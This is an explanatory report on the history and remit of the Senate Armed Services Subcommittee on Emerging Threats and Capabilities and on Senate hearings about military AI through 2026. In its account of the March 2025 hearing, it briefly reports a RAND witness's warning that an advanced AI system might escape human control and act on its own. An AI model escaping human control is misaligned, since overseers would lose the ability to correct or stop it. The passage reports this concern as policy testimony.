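# The Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities: its founding and changing remit over defense technology

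## Why the subcommittee was created in 1999 and what powers it has

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities is one of seven subcommittees of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator John Warner, a Virginia Republican and the committee's new chairman, created it in January 1999. It covers defense science and technology, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, as well as weapons of mass destruction and special operations forces. It also covered cyber matters until 2017, when the committee gave those to a new Cybersecurity subcommittee. POPVOX's *Armed Services* lists Joni Ernst of Iowa as chair and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as ranking member (the senior member of the minority party).

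The subcommittee now shares oversight of military AI with the Cybersecurity subcommittee and the full Armed Services Committee. Its powers, on AI and every other subject, come from the full committee.

### The committee's hold on defense research

The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 created the full Senate Armed Services Committee by merging the Military Affairs and Naval Affairs committees, which dated from 1816. Under Rule XXV of the Standing Rules of the Senate, the committee receives all proposed legislation on ten subjects, listed in its *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2001), the official account of its work in 1999 and 2000. The subjects range from "common defense" to the naval petroleum reserves outside Alaska, and include "military research and development." The committee decides how to divide them among its subcommittees, and in 1999 that decision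 was largely the chairman's.

Most of the committee's leverage comes from its influence over spending. *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities* (1999), from the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), distinguishes between two kinds of spending bill. An authorization sets policy and gives an agency permission to spend, while an appropriation provides the money. The Armed Services Committee writes the Senate's version of the yearly defense authorization, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and a separate Appropriations Committee handles appropriations.

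A 1959 law required Congress to authorize purchases of aircraft, missiles and naval vessels every year. Congress extended the rule in 1962 to research on those weapons, and in 1963 to all research, development, testing and evaluation by the Defense Department. The requirement is now in section 114 of title 10 of the US Code. The 2001 version of that section barred Congress from appropriating funds for military research unless they had been "specifically authorized by law". The Pentagon therefore has to bring its research budget before the Armed Services committees every year, which gives senators a regular chance to add conditions to research programs.

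Authorization does not guarantee funding, however. In March 1998, Rick Santorum, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the committee's technology subcommittee, complained that the Appropriations Committee had supported defense research less strongly than his subcommittee had, as AIP reported in *Senate Hearing on Defense Research Request* (1998).

### What a subcommittee can do, and what it cannot do alone

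Under the rules that the committee adopted in March 1999, a subcommittee could hold hearings, take evidence and report its findings to the full committee. It could close a session to the public by a recorded majority vote if, for example, a witness was going to discuss secret matters. Its chairman set hearing dates after consulting the chairman of the full committee. Subcommittees also take part in the markup of the NDAA, the stage at which members amend the bill and vote on it. In 2000, the subcommittees and the full committee held their markups between May 2 and May 9.

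Only the full committee could send a bill to the Senate, and only with a majority of its members actually present. A subcommittee also needed the approval of a majority of the full committee to subpoena a witness. All staff worked directly for the chairman or the ranking member of the full committee, and many served several subcommittees at once, according to Government Executive's *Senate Armed Services Committee at a Glance* (1999). This made the subcommittees easy to rearrange, and it must also have left their chairmen with few resources independent of Warner's.

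Senate committees adopt and publish their rules for each new Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Rules in the 115th Congress*. Roger Wicker, the committee's present chairman, had its current rules printed in the Congressional Record (2025).

A provision that begins in the subcommittee must pass several more stages to become law, and its funding depends on a separate appropriations bill. The first bill the new panel worked on was the NDAA for fiscal year 2000. By the time the full committee met to mark it up on May 10, 1999, the committee and its subcommittees had heard 243 witnesses at 49 hearings. The committee sent the bill to the Senate on May 17, and senators offered 148 amendments before passing it 92 to 3 on May 27. House and Senate negotiators spent part of the summer reconciling their two versions, both chambers voted again in September, and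 the President signed the bill on October 5.

### An old technology panel with a new name

According to Government Executive, Warner abolished the Subcommittee on Acquisition and Technology to replace it with Emerging Threats. In 1997 and 1998, Santorum chaired the older panel and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, was its ranking member. *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Acquisition and Technology* (1998), from AIP, listed the panel's jurisdiction as military research, development, testing and evaluation, along with the defense technology base. The technology base is the part of the research budget that pays for basic research, applied research and early technology development. A year later, AIP listed it under Emerging Threats.

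The membership fits that account. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2006), which covers 1997 and 1998, lists seven senators on the old panel, and all seven joined the new one. Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, moved up to become the first chairman, and Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, became the first ranking member. Santorum, Lieberman, Bob Smith, Olympia Snowe and Edward Kennedy stayed on as ordinary members. The other two members, Jeff Sessions and Robert Byrd, were new.

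Responsibility for the "acquisition" half of the old title seems to have moved to the Readiness subcommittee, which became "Readiness and Management Support" in 1999. Its part of that year's bill included changes to how the Pentagon buys commercial services.

The technology panel had changed its name before. A 1988 letter from the Senate Armed Services Committee refers to a Subcommittee on Defense Industry and Technology. In March 1995, the Pentagon's acquisition chief delivered the testimony in Kaminski (1995), *The FY96 DOD Technology Base Program*, to a Subcommittee on Defense Technology, Acquisition and Industrial Base. Emerging Threats and Capabilities was at least the panel's fourth name in eleven years, and the first without the word "technology".

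### What Warner wanted it for

The subcommittee's official purpose, according to the committee's activities report for 1999 and 2000, was to provide "a focus" for the Defense Department's efforts against new threats, including the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, international terrorism, information warfare and drug trafficking. It also received "budgetary oversight" of the technology base, responsibility for examining non-traditional military operations, and oversight of procurement and research at US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the country's special operations forces.

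Warner's own remarks were narrower. Opening the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing of February 2, 1999, on threats to national security, he tied the new subcommittee to the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to the "ever increasing tempo of terrorism". He did not mention the technology base, although he had just said that good intelligence helps planners decide which research will be needed. He emphasized the same threats in the committee's press release of May 14, 1999, saying, "We must prepare now for non-traditional threats to our national security," and calling the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by terrorists the most frightening possibility.

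According to Government Executive, the committee had lost some of its intellectual reputation since the days of Sam Nunn, its long-serving Democratic chairman, and Warner was bringing in policy experts from other committees to rebuild it. The magazine wrote that the new panel would handle "terrorism, nuclear proliferation, and other intellectually sexy issues". This is the magazine's interpretation and doesn't prove Warner's motives, but he may have been concerned about both terrorism and the committee's standing.

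### The first hearings

Roberts began with a subcommittee hearing on March 5, 1999, about emerging threats in general. The Senate Armed Services Committee's notice lists no serving Defense Department official. The witnesses were Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations; Robert Ellsworth, a former deputy secretary of defense; Charles Boyd, a retired general who ran the National Security Study Group; and Andrew Krepinevich, the head of a defense think tank. The hearing appears to have been meant to set an agenda.

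The March 16 hearing was more specific. It covered information warfare and the protection of critical infrastructure, and opened with a classified briefing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's witness list included the heads of the FBI's infrastructure protection center and the military's task force for computer network defense, a senior Pentagon official, and the retired general who had chaired a presidential commission on the problem. Cyber defense already involved both civilian and military agencies, and in 1999 the committee handled it through the Emerging Threats subcommittee.

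On April 20 the panel turned to the science and technology budget, a responsibility it had inherited. The witnesses included the officials in charge of research and acquisition for the Army and Navy, the deputy to their Air Force counterpart, and Frank Fernandez, the director of DARPA, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's notice for the hearing. The lead witness was Jacques Gansler, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and technology. According to his joint statement with Delores Etter, the deputy under secretary for science and technology, the Pentagon wanted roughly $34 billion for research and development, including $7.4 billion for science and technology. DARPA would get about $2 billion of that $7.4 billion, the largest single share.

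### Why threats and technology went to one panel

Gansler and Etter (1999), in *Science and Technology Overview*, made the best case for pairing threats with capabilities, though they may not have intended to. They argued that with no rival superpower left, hostile states and terrorist groups would avoid matching American forces "plane-for-plane, ship-for-ship, or tank-for-tank" and turn instead to biological and chemical weapons, information warfare and cheap missiles. These enemies could buy much of what they needed on the open market, including satellite imagery and navigation, and hire people who knew how to use it. The United States therefore had to develop countermeasures, such as vaccines and defenses for its computer networks, and speed up its own research to stay ahead. On this view, technology is both the source of the new threats and the remedy, so a panel that oversaw only threats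 or only capabilities would miss half of the problem.

Gansler and Etter had a reason to emphasize emerging threats, since they were asking a subcommittee on that subject for money, and only one of their five weapons goals was devoted to the less traditional kind. But the House panel that authorized military research, under Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania, also combined research with emerging threats, as Warner's committee had, though it kept its name. It held a hearing on March 11, 1999, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999). The Federation of American Scientists' *1999 Congressional Hearings* lists the subject as preparedness for terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and Etter was one of the witnesses.

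Warner may also have had practical reasons for giving the subcommittee the technology base. The committee had six subcommittees both before and after his change. If he wanted a panel on threats without adding a seventh subcommittee, he had to eliminate an existing one and reassign its work. The four threats also lacked a budget of their own. Money for counterterrorism was so scattered that the committee's 1999 bill tried to gather it into a single account. A panel responsible only for the threats could have held hearings but found few budget lines of its own in the NDAA, whereas the technology base gave it several billion dollars to oversee.

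Warner's public remarks do not settle why the subcommittee was given both threats and technology. He probably wanted a panel on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, which then inherited technology from the subcommittee it replaced. The members tried to connect the two subjects. Their first markup included provisions meant to keep defense research "threat-based" and added $170 million for science and technology, a little over 2 percent of the request, including $15 million for basic Army research on terrorism. The bill also provided for 17 new National Guard teams to respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction, 12 more than the administration had requested, and an additional $116.6 million for special operations forces.

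### A busy panel without exclusive rights

Emerging Threats held 15 of the 70 subcommittee hearings and meetings that the committee counted in 1999 and 2000, tying Readiness for the most. Acquisition and Technology had held 10 of 62 in the previous two years. In October 1999 the Emerging Threats panel held a hearing on biological attacks against American agriculture, with the president of Kansas State University among the witnesses, which may partly reflect the chairman's home state. In March 2000 it returned to the research budget, with the testimony in Gansler and Etter (2000), *Defense Wide Research and Development*, and three days later, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee notice (2000), to the Pentagon's programs against terrorism.

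The full committee could still take up the same subjects itself. It held a hearing on terrorism on March 9, 1999, four days after the new panel's first, and another on counternarcotics in April 2000. After suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole that October, the full committee heard the testimony. The Personnel subcommittee also held a hearing on vaccines against biological weapons.

The committee also split computer security among several subcommittees, although "information warfare" was in the new Emerging Threats panel's founding brief. It divided much of the work according to whose budget would pay for it. In the 1999 bill, the Emerging Threats subcommittee's section added $120 million to protect the Defense Department's information systems. The Strategic subcommittee's section had $35 million for computer security at the Energy Department's facilities, and the Seapower subcommittee's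 had money for the security of a Navy-wide intranet. The Readiness subcommittee had held the hearing on the Year 2000 computer problem.

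## What the written remit has covered, from 1999 to the present

The committee set out the Emerging Threats subcommittee's original purpose in two paragraphs of its activities report for 1999 and 2000, published in 2001. It has since published fuller jurisdiction statements, which list the policies, budget accounts, Pentagon offices and agencies that each subcommittee oversees. None of these statements mentions AI. Science and technology, DARPA and special operations have stayed with Emerging Threats in the statements since 2011. In 2015 the subcommittee lost most of its work on nonproliferation and gained oversight of the intelligence agencies. It also took over cyber programs from the Strategic Forces subcommittee that year, but these moved to the new Cybersecurity subcommittee in 2017.

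The table shows which subcommittee was responsible for each subject. The committee used the same wording for Emerging Threats in 2011–12 and 2013–14, so those years share a column.

| Subject | 1999 purpose | 2011–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–18 | Latest posted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats; information-technology research to Cybersecurity | As in 2017–18, but with an apparent error in the budget line |
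| DARPA | Not named | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats |
| Special operations | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Emerging Threats | Mostly Emerging Threats | Nonproliferation to Strategic Forces; chemical and biological defense stays | Same division | Same division |
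| Intelligence agencies | Strategic Forces | Strategic Forces | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats | Emerging Threats |
| Cyber | Emerging Threats ("information warfare") | Mostly Strategic Forces | Emerging Threats | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |

The contents of these web pages help to date them. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page for 2015–16 survives in a version from about January 2017. According to a note at the top, the committee had not yet settled assignments for the 115th Congress and was still showing those of the 114th (2015–16). The members match the January 14, 2015, rosters in the committee's activities report for those years. The committee's statement for 2017–18 names James Inhofe as chairman, so the surviving copy must date from after his predecessor, John McCain, died in August 2018. The statement's wording on the Cybersecurity subcommittee is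 older, because Inside Defense quoted it in 2017.

### What stayed with the subcommittee

The 2011–12 statement, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee Structure for the Committee on Armed Services*, stays close to the 1999 purpose but also includes homeland defense, foreign military sales, technology exports, peacekeeping and the training of partner forces. The agencies it lists are Special Operations Command, Northern Command, DARPA, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (which works against weapons of mass destruction) and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (which manages arms sales and military aid).

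The list of agencies has since changed. Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, dropped off the list in 2017–18, although homeland defense remained part of the remit. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency was missing in 2015–16 and then returned. DARPA and Special Operations Command have been on every list.

The committee has listed research more prominently in some years than in others. In 2015–16 it named cyber security, intelligence, counterterrorism and homeland security as the subcommittee's main responsibilities, and put the technology base among "special additional areas" with special operations and counternarcotics. In 2017–18, after cyber security had moved to another panel, it listed science and technology first. The order probably made little difference, since the subcommittee oversaw DARPA and the technology base budget in both periods.

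The Pentagon's top research post also rose in rank. Until 2016 Emerging Threats oversaw an assistant secretary for research and engineering, and by the end of 2018 it oversaw an under secretary. For a time the committee listed both posts.

Emerging Threats has never overseen all defense research. The Airland and Seapower subcommittees handle most research on the weapons of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Strategic Forces handles research on nuclear weapons, missile defense and space. Readiness and Management Support is responsible for "defense industrial and technology base policies," which sounds much like Emerging Threats' own responsibility. But Readiness seems to oversee the companies and facilities that defense production depends on, while Emerging Threats reviews the early-stage research budget.

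### Nonproliferation and intelligence change places

Nonproliferation was a substantial part of the subcommittee's early work. Its section of the 1999 defense bill authorized over $718 million for Defense and Energy Department programs in the former Soviet Union, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's press release that May. The section required the President to certify again that Russia was complying with arms control agreements before the Pentagon could spend its share. It also barred the Energy Department from starting to spend money on its program for Russia's closed nuclear cities until Russia agreed to shut weapons facilities there.

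The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page for 2013–14, archived in December 2014, still listed nonproliferation work under Emerging Threats, including the Nunn-Lugar program, which pays to secure and dismantle weapons left over from the Soviet Union. McCain, an Arizona Republican, became chairman of the full committee in January 2015. The 2015–16 statement lists both the nonproliferation programs and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency under Strategic Forces, so the change almost certainly dates from the start of his chairmanship.

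Oversight of the intelligence agencies moved in the opposite direction, from Strategic Forces to Emerging Threats, in 2015. Strategic Forces had reviewed strategic intelligence in 1999, and through 2014 it oversaw the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, along with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agencies for spy satellites and for maps and imagery. Emerging Threats took over all four, as well as oversight of the under secretary of defense for intelligence.

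The statements don't include reasons for the exchange, but moving nonproliferation to Strategic Forces made administrative sense. That subcommittee already oversaw the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs its nonproliferation programs. Before 2015, Strategic Forces was responsible for the agency while another subcommittee was responsible for some of its main programs.

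The exchange left two subcommittees dividing counterproliferation, which includes both stopping the spread of these weapons and defending against them. Strategic Forces has most of the work on stopping their spread. Emerging Threats kept the budgets for chemical and biological defense and for destroying old chemical weapons, and since 2017–18 its responsibilities have included "countering weapons of mass destruction." The assistant secretary in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs has been on Strategic Forces' list since at least 2011, so the budget for protection against nerve gas and the official responsible for it may fall under different subcommittees.

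Some online descriptions of Emerging Threats are more than a decade out of date and still list the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Energy Department's nonproliferation programs in its remit.

### Cyber returns for two years

Emerging Threats oversaw the main cyber programs for only part of the period from 1999 to 2017. By 2011 the committee had moved "cyber space programs" and the budget for cyberspace systems to Strategic Forces. Emerging Threats kept a research account for information warfare and some responsibility for information operations.

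They returned to the remit in 2015, along with Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. The committee was already paying close attention to the subject. Its second meeting that year was a closed briefing on North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures, and in March the full committee heard from the head of Cyber Command.

Emerging Threats held its own hearing on April 14, 2015, chaired by Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican. According to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015), she said it was the committee's fourth hearing on cyber in that Congress and hoped it would be the first of many for her subcommittee. She objected that only about 8 percent of the $5.5 billion the Pentagon wanted for cyber seemed to be for Cyber Command and for training and equipping its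 planned force of 6,200 people. She worried that the force would lack the tools to deter or defeat an attacker.

### McCain creates a separate panel

McCain moved cyber again less than two years later. He announced a new cybersecurity subcommittee on January 4, 2017, and on January 18 he and Jack Reed, the full committee's ranking member, named Mike Rounds of South Dakota to chair it, according to *Senate Armed Services Committee Creates New Cybersecurity Subcommittee* (2017), a note by the law firm Jones Day. Bill Nelson of Florida became the subcommittee's ranking member. *New Senate Cybersecurity Subcommittee?*, a post on the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO, had reported after the first announcement that Lindsey Graham would be chairman, but he became an ordinary member.

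McCain wanted the government to have a consistent policy for responding to cyberattacks. He had criticized the Obama administration for deciding its response case by case, according to CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity subcommittee formed under Senate Armed Services*. SoS-VO's post also mentions a wish to define what counts as a cyberattack.

McCain had made the same complaint at an earlier hearing, when he told Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, that a "broad strokes strategy" did not satisfy the law. The integrated cyber policy Congress had required was already a year late, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

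Russian interference in the 2016 election made cybersecurity more urgent. US intelligence agencies had just published evidence linking Russian officials to the hacking of American politicians, political organizations, think tanks and lobbying firms. Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Armed Services details role of new cybersecurity subcommittee* connected the new panel to the reports of Russian hacking and to the need for a deterrence policy.

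The new leaders also talked about deterrence. Rounds had argued in an opinion article that the government needed to define when a cyberattack calls for a military response. Nelson wanted consequences severe enough that enemies would not attack. CyberScoop noted that Rounds, two years into his first term, had little relevant experience, though he had sponsored a bill to punish Iranian hackers.

Nelson knew the subject from Emerging Threats, where he had been ranking member in 2015–16. Fischer, who had chaired Emerging Threats, also joined the Cybersecurity subcommittee, as did Graham and Kirsten Gillibrand, so four of its nine members had served on Emerging Threats in the previous Congress. The committee therefore kept most of its experience with cyber, but much of it moved to the new subcommittee. Emerging Threats got new leaders, Joni Ernst and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, according to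 Defense Daily's *SASC Announces Subcommittee Chairs*.

### One commander and two subcommittees

The Cybersecurity subcommittee received oversight of Cyber Command and of the Pentagon's principal adviser on cyber forces. It also received oversight of the budgets for cyber research and equipment, and of research on the "Information Technology base." Emerging Threats kept oversight of the NSA.

This split was awkward because the same officer, at that time Admiral Michael Rogers, led both Cyber Command and the NSA. The committee had previously kept the agency and cyber programs together, under Strategic Forces through 2014 and under Emerging Threats in 2015–16. Now Rogers answered to one subcommittee for his command and to another for his agency. If he wanted money for a tool that both organizations would use, each subcommittee had a reason to ask about it.

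McCain had wanted Cyber Command and the NSA to remain under one leader. In September 2016 he promised to block any attempt by the Obama administration to separate them and threatened to oppose the confirmation of a new NSA director, according to Defense Daily's *Sen. McCain Vows To Oppose Splitting Cyber Command And NSA*. Four months later he divided the oversight of them. The two positions are an odd combination, but they are compatible because a committee can examine organizations separately even when they share a leader.

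Nelson's remarks at the 2015 hearing offer a possible justification. He thought Cyber Command had inherited too much of its strategy from the NSA's intelligence culture. The Pentagon had at first assumed that military cyber operations would extend the NSA's work and use the same tools and infrastructure, an assumption he called flawed. He thought the NSA would remain a critical partner but that the command needed its own capabilities. If he was right, there was a case for giving the command a subcommittee focused on building them.

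The wording of the new remit also makes the division between the two subcommittees less clear. Besides Cyber Command, the Cybersecurity subcommittee oversees "the cyber capabilities of the DOD components, commands, and agencies." The NSA is a Defense Department agency, so the new subcommittee can claim an interest in its cyber work even though Emerging Threats oversees the agency as a whole. Sen. Mike Rounds' office went a little further in *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 116th Congress*, claiming "primary jurisdiction" over all of the Defense Department's cyber-related oversight and legislation. Rounds had an interest in reading his remit broadly, but the text partly supports him.

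The division of research is just as loose. Emerging Threats has the "technology base" and Cybersecurity has the "Information Technology base," but the committee has not explained the boundary between them, so a DARPA computer science program could plausibly belong to either subcommittee.

### The version now on the website

In April 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page was still headed "118th Congress," which ended in January 2025. It listed Reed as chairman and Roger Wicker as ranking member, although Wicker had since become chairman. It described the Emerging Threats subcommittee's responsibilities in the same words as in 2017–18. The Cybersecurity subcommittee's responsibilities had expanded to include the chief information officers of the Defense Department and the military services, who manage networks and computer systems, and the services' principal cyber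 advisers.

The budget line for Emerging Threats looks like a mistake, probably pasted from the entry for Airland. It gives the subcommittee Army and Air Force research and procurement "less technology base, space, cyber, nuclear weapons, special operations, and ammunition." The same words appear in Airland's entry, where they make sense. Taken literally, the line would give both subcommittees the same accounts and take the technology base and special operations budgets away from Emerging Threats without assigning them to another subcommittee. Emerging Threats would still oversee DARPA and Special Operations Command, but not their budgets.

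The subcommittee's recent work supports that explanation. In 2026 it held a hearing on science and technology priorities in the fiscal year 2027 budget request, listed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the science and technology priorities*. The witnesses were Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The subcommittee would have had little reason to call them if its remit had excluded the technology base.

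Descriptions of the subcommittee in the current Congress suggest that its remit has changed little. Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025) lists the subjects of Ernst's subcommittee as intelligence, counterterrorism, special operations, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking. Breaking Defense's profile of Elissa Slotkin adds security cooperation, information operations and homeland defense. These are a trade publication's summaries, not a new jurisdiction statement, and the Ernst profile omits science and technology, which the 2026 hearing shows the panel still handles.

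### AI in the House remit but not the Senate's

The committee's statements of the remit do not mention AI, but this is weak evidence about how much attention senators pay to it. The statements name few specific technologies, and they also omit biotechnology. They describe most research by its stage, budget account or the service that pays for it, so new technologies can fall under an existing heading without a change to the list.

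AI fits under several of those headings. Emerging Threats has the strongest general claim to AI research because its remit includes science and technology, DARPA and the under secretary for research and engineering. Its responsibility for the intelligence agencies should also cover their use of AI. Cybersecurity has a claim through information-technology research, AI in cyber operations and, more recently, the chief information officers. Readiness has "information technology management policy (excluding cyber)," which could include AI for logistics or accounting. An AI system aboard an Army vehicle or a fighter aircraft would probably go to Airland first.

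The House Armed Services Committee has been more explicit. In 2021 it dissolved its Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee and divided the work between two new panels. One was the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, led by James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat. The committee's announcement listed eight subjects for it, including "Artificial Intelligence Policy and Programs." Langevin and Adam Smith, the full committee's chairman, credited the old subcommittee with advancing AI but wanted "a more targeted focus" as the technology developed.

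Besides AI, Langevin's list included cyber forces, information technology, science and technology, most defense-wide research and the rules for buying software. A House member with a question about an AI research program that also involved networks and software purchases could therefore start with one subcommittee. In the Senate, the Emerging Threats and Cybersecurity subcommittees share most of the work on these subjects, and Readiness handles some of it.

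The second House panel, under Ruben Gallego of Arizona, received intelligence, special operations, counterterrorism and counterproliferation, according to Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel*. Like the Senate, the House separated cyber forces from intelligence, but it put science and technology with cyber, while the Senate had left it with intelligence and special operations. The House still did not give one panel everything connected with AI. Defense One noted that disinformation, which it linked to AI, seemed likely to fall to Gallego's subcommittee.

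## Which panels have held hearings on military AI

The Emerging Threats subcommittee, the Cybersecurity subcommittee and the full committee have held hearings on military AI. Emerging Threats has questioned the officials who run the Pentagon's research. Cybersecurity has held at least three hearings with AI in the title, and has drawn more of its witnesses from software companies and think tanks. The full committee tends to take up AI as part of larger subjects, such as drones or the defense budget.

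The table is a selection, because AI also comes up at hearings on other subjects.

| Date | Panel | Subject and witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2019 | Emerging Threats | The Pentagon's AI programs: officials from DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| February 23, 2021 | Full committee | Emerging technologies: Eric Schmidt, Microsoft's president and the head of a defense industry association |
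| April 21, 2021 | Emerging Threats | Science and technology: DARPA's deputy director and research leaders from the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| May 3, 2022 | Cybersecurity | AI in cyberspace operations |
| April 19, 2023 | Cybersecurity | AI and machine learning in defense: RAND, Palantir and Shift5 |
| March 25, 2025 | Cybersecurity | AI for cyber operations: RAND, Scale AI and Cohere |
| March 5, 2026 | Full committee | Small drones: three Pentagon officials |
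| March 24, 2026 | Cybersecurity | Pentagon networks: the chief information officer and the general who runs the networks |
| April 30, 2026 | Full committee | Defense budget: Secretary Pete Hegseth |
| May 19, 2026 | Emerging Threats | Science and technology priorities: Under Secretary Emil Michael and three service research officials |

### From research programs to software companies

The Emerging Threats subcommittee's March 2019 hearing was its first of that Congress. Joni Ernst opened it by asking how the Pentagon could adopt AI faster and coordinate "hundreds of disparate AI efforts," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021).

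Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, wrote that the agency had more than 24 programs to advance AI and over 55 others that used it. He also warned that AI was brittle. He showed the senators how faint digital noise added to a picture of a panda led an AI system to label it a gibbon, and how a small sticker on a stop sign led a system to mistake it for a speed limit sign.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to put existing AI into use. He had a staff of 30. The center's first projects were to predict when helicopters would need maintenance and to help respond to wildfires and hurricanes. It was also planning a cyber defense project with Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

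Highnam returned to the subcommittee in April 2021 with three research leaders from the military services (DVIDS, *Military Leaders Speak to Senate Committee on Technology*, 2021). The hearing's title, *To Receive Testimony on Science and Technology* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021), does not mention AI, though DARPA's research portfolio included a lot of it.

The full committee held its own hearing in February 2021 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security*, 2021). The defense industry association NDIA listed its president, Hawk Carlisle, as a witness alongside Eric Schmidt and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the time. In his written testimony, *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (2021), he said he would assess American leadership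 in technology and make recommendations for the Pentagon.

The Cybersecurity subcommittee's first AI hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022), was close to its remit. Its next, in April 2023, was much broader. At that hearing, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then the chairman, asked about bias in algorithms, ethics and the ownership of military data (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Mike Rounds, then the ranking member, was more interested in how AI could detect intruders and how enemies could exploit it.

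Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, wanted the government to make companies report large AI training runs and the Pentagon to require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir complained that the Pentagon could not use the best language models on its secret networks. He proposed spending at least 5 percent of the budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries." Rounds also asked about an open letter on pausing the development of advanced AI, and all three witnesses opposed a pause, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*. Most of this had little to do with cyber forces, so the subcommittee evidently read its remit broadly.

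### Cybersecurity's hearing in March 2025

The open part of the March 2025 hearing lasted just under an hour, and only Rounds and Jacky Rosen of Nevada attended. They had already met in closed session with experts from Cyber Command, DARPA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Rounds wanted to know how the military could use AI to build cyber weapons, detect threats and automate its defenses.

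Jim Mitre of RAND asked the senators to imagine that a company had announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between cyber offense and defense. Mitre was talking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, and he thought it might create five problems:

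- A country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that left its enemy unable to retaliate.
- Power might shift toward the countries that adopted the technology best.
- Amateurs might get help in building dangerous weapons.
- An AI system might escape human control and act on its own.
- The race to build the technology might itself cause a conflict.

The two company witnesses were more concerned with getting AI into use. Dan Tadross of Scale AI said the military was wasting data by erasing or storing away staff chat records after exercises, when they could have helped train and test AI systems. He wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to do much of the routine staff work behind a commander's decisions. David Ferris of Cohere recommended small models that could run on two graphics chips. He also recommended raising the usual $250,000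 limit on purchases without competition when the military needed AI urgently. Both companies sell this kind of technology and stood to benefit if the military followed their advice.

Rosen asked how to write safeguards and tests that would not hold back innovation. Tadross replied that AI models often scored too well on public tests because the questions were in their training data. Scale AI was working with the Pentagon's AI office on private tests for military tasks.

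The senators also discussed human control of weapons. Rounds said drones in the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan had identified targets without a human in the loop. He asked when a person should make each decision, when a person should only arm and supervise a system, and when the system could act alone. Ferris said a person still made or supervised the decisions in current uses of AI. Tadross thought the answer depended on speed, since a ship's defenses may have to react faster than its crew can. Rosen was uneasy about removing people from the decision, because people on the ground would still suffer the consequences.

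### Emerging Threats' hearing in May 2026

The Emerging Threats hearing of May 19, 2026, was about the budget, so its witnesses were officials defending their requests. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technologies from 14 to six, including "applied artificial intelligence," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. He said 1.4 million people had used the department's AI tools, up from 80,000 before it introduced its GenAI.mil platform.

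Michael told the senators to expect two large requests, one for computing power and one for autonomous warfare. Ernst said the budget for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225 million to $55 billion. In their research, the Army planned to rely more on commercial work in autonomy, and the Air Force had accepted some near-term risk in AI for aircraft that operate alongside crewed ones.

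Ernst thought policy was falling behind the spending. She asked whether the Pentagon had formally reviewed its rules to see if they were keeping pace, and mentioned Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" but did not say whether a review had taken place. He wanted the rules to reflect different levels of risk. His examples included mine-hunting systems and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch.

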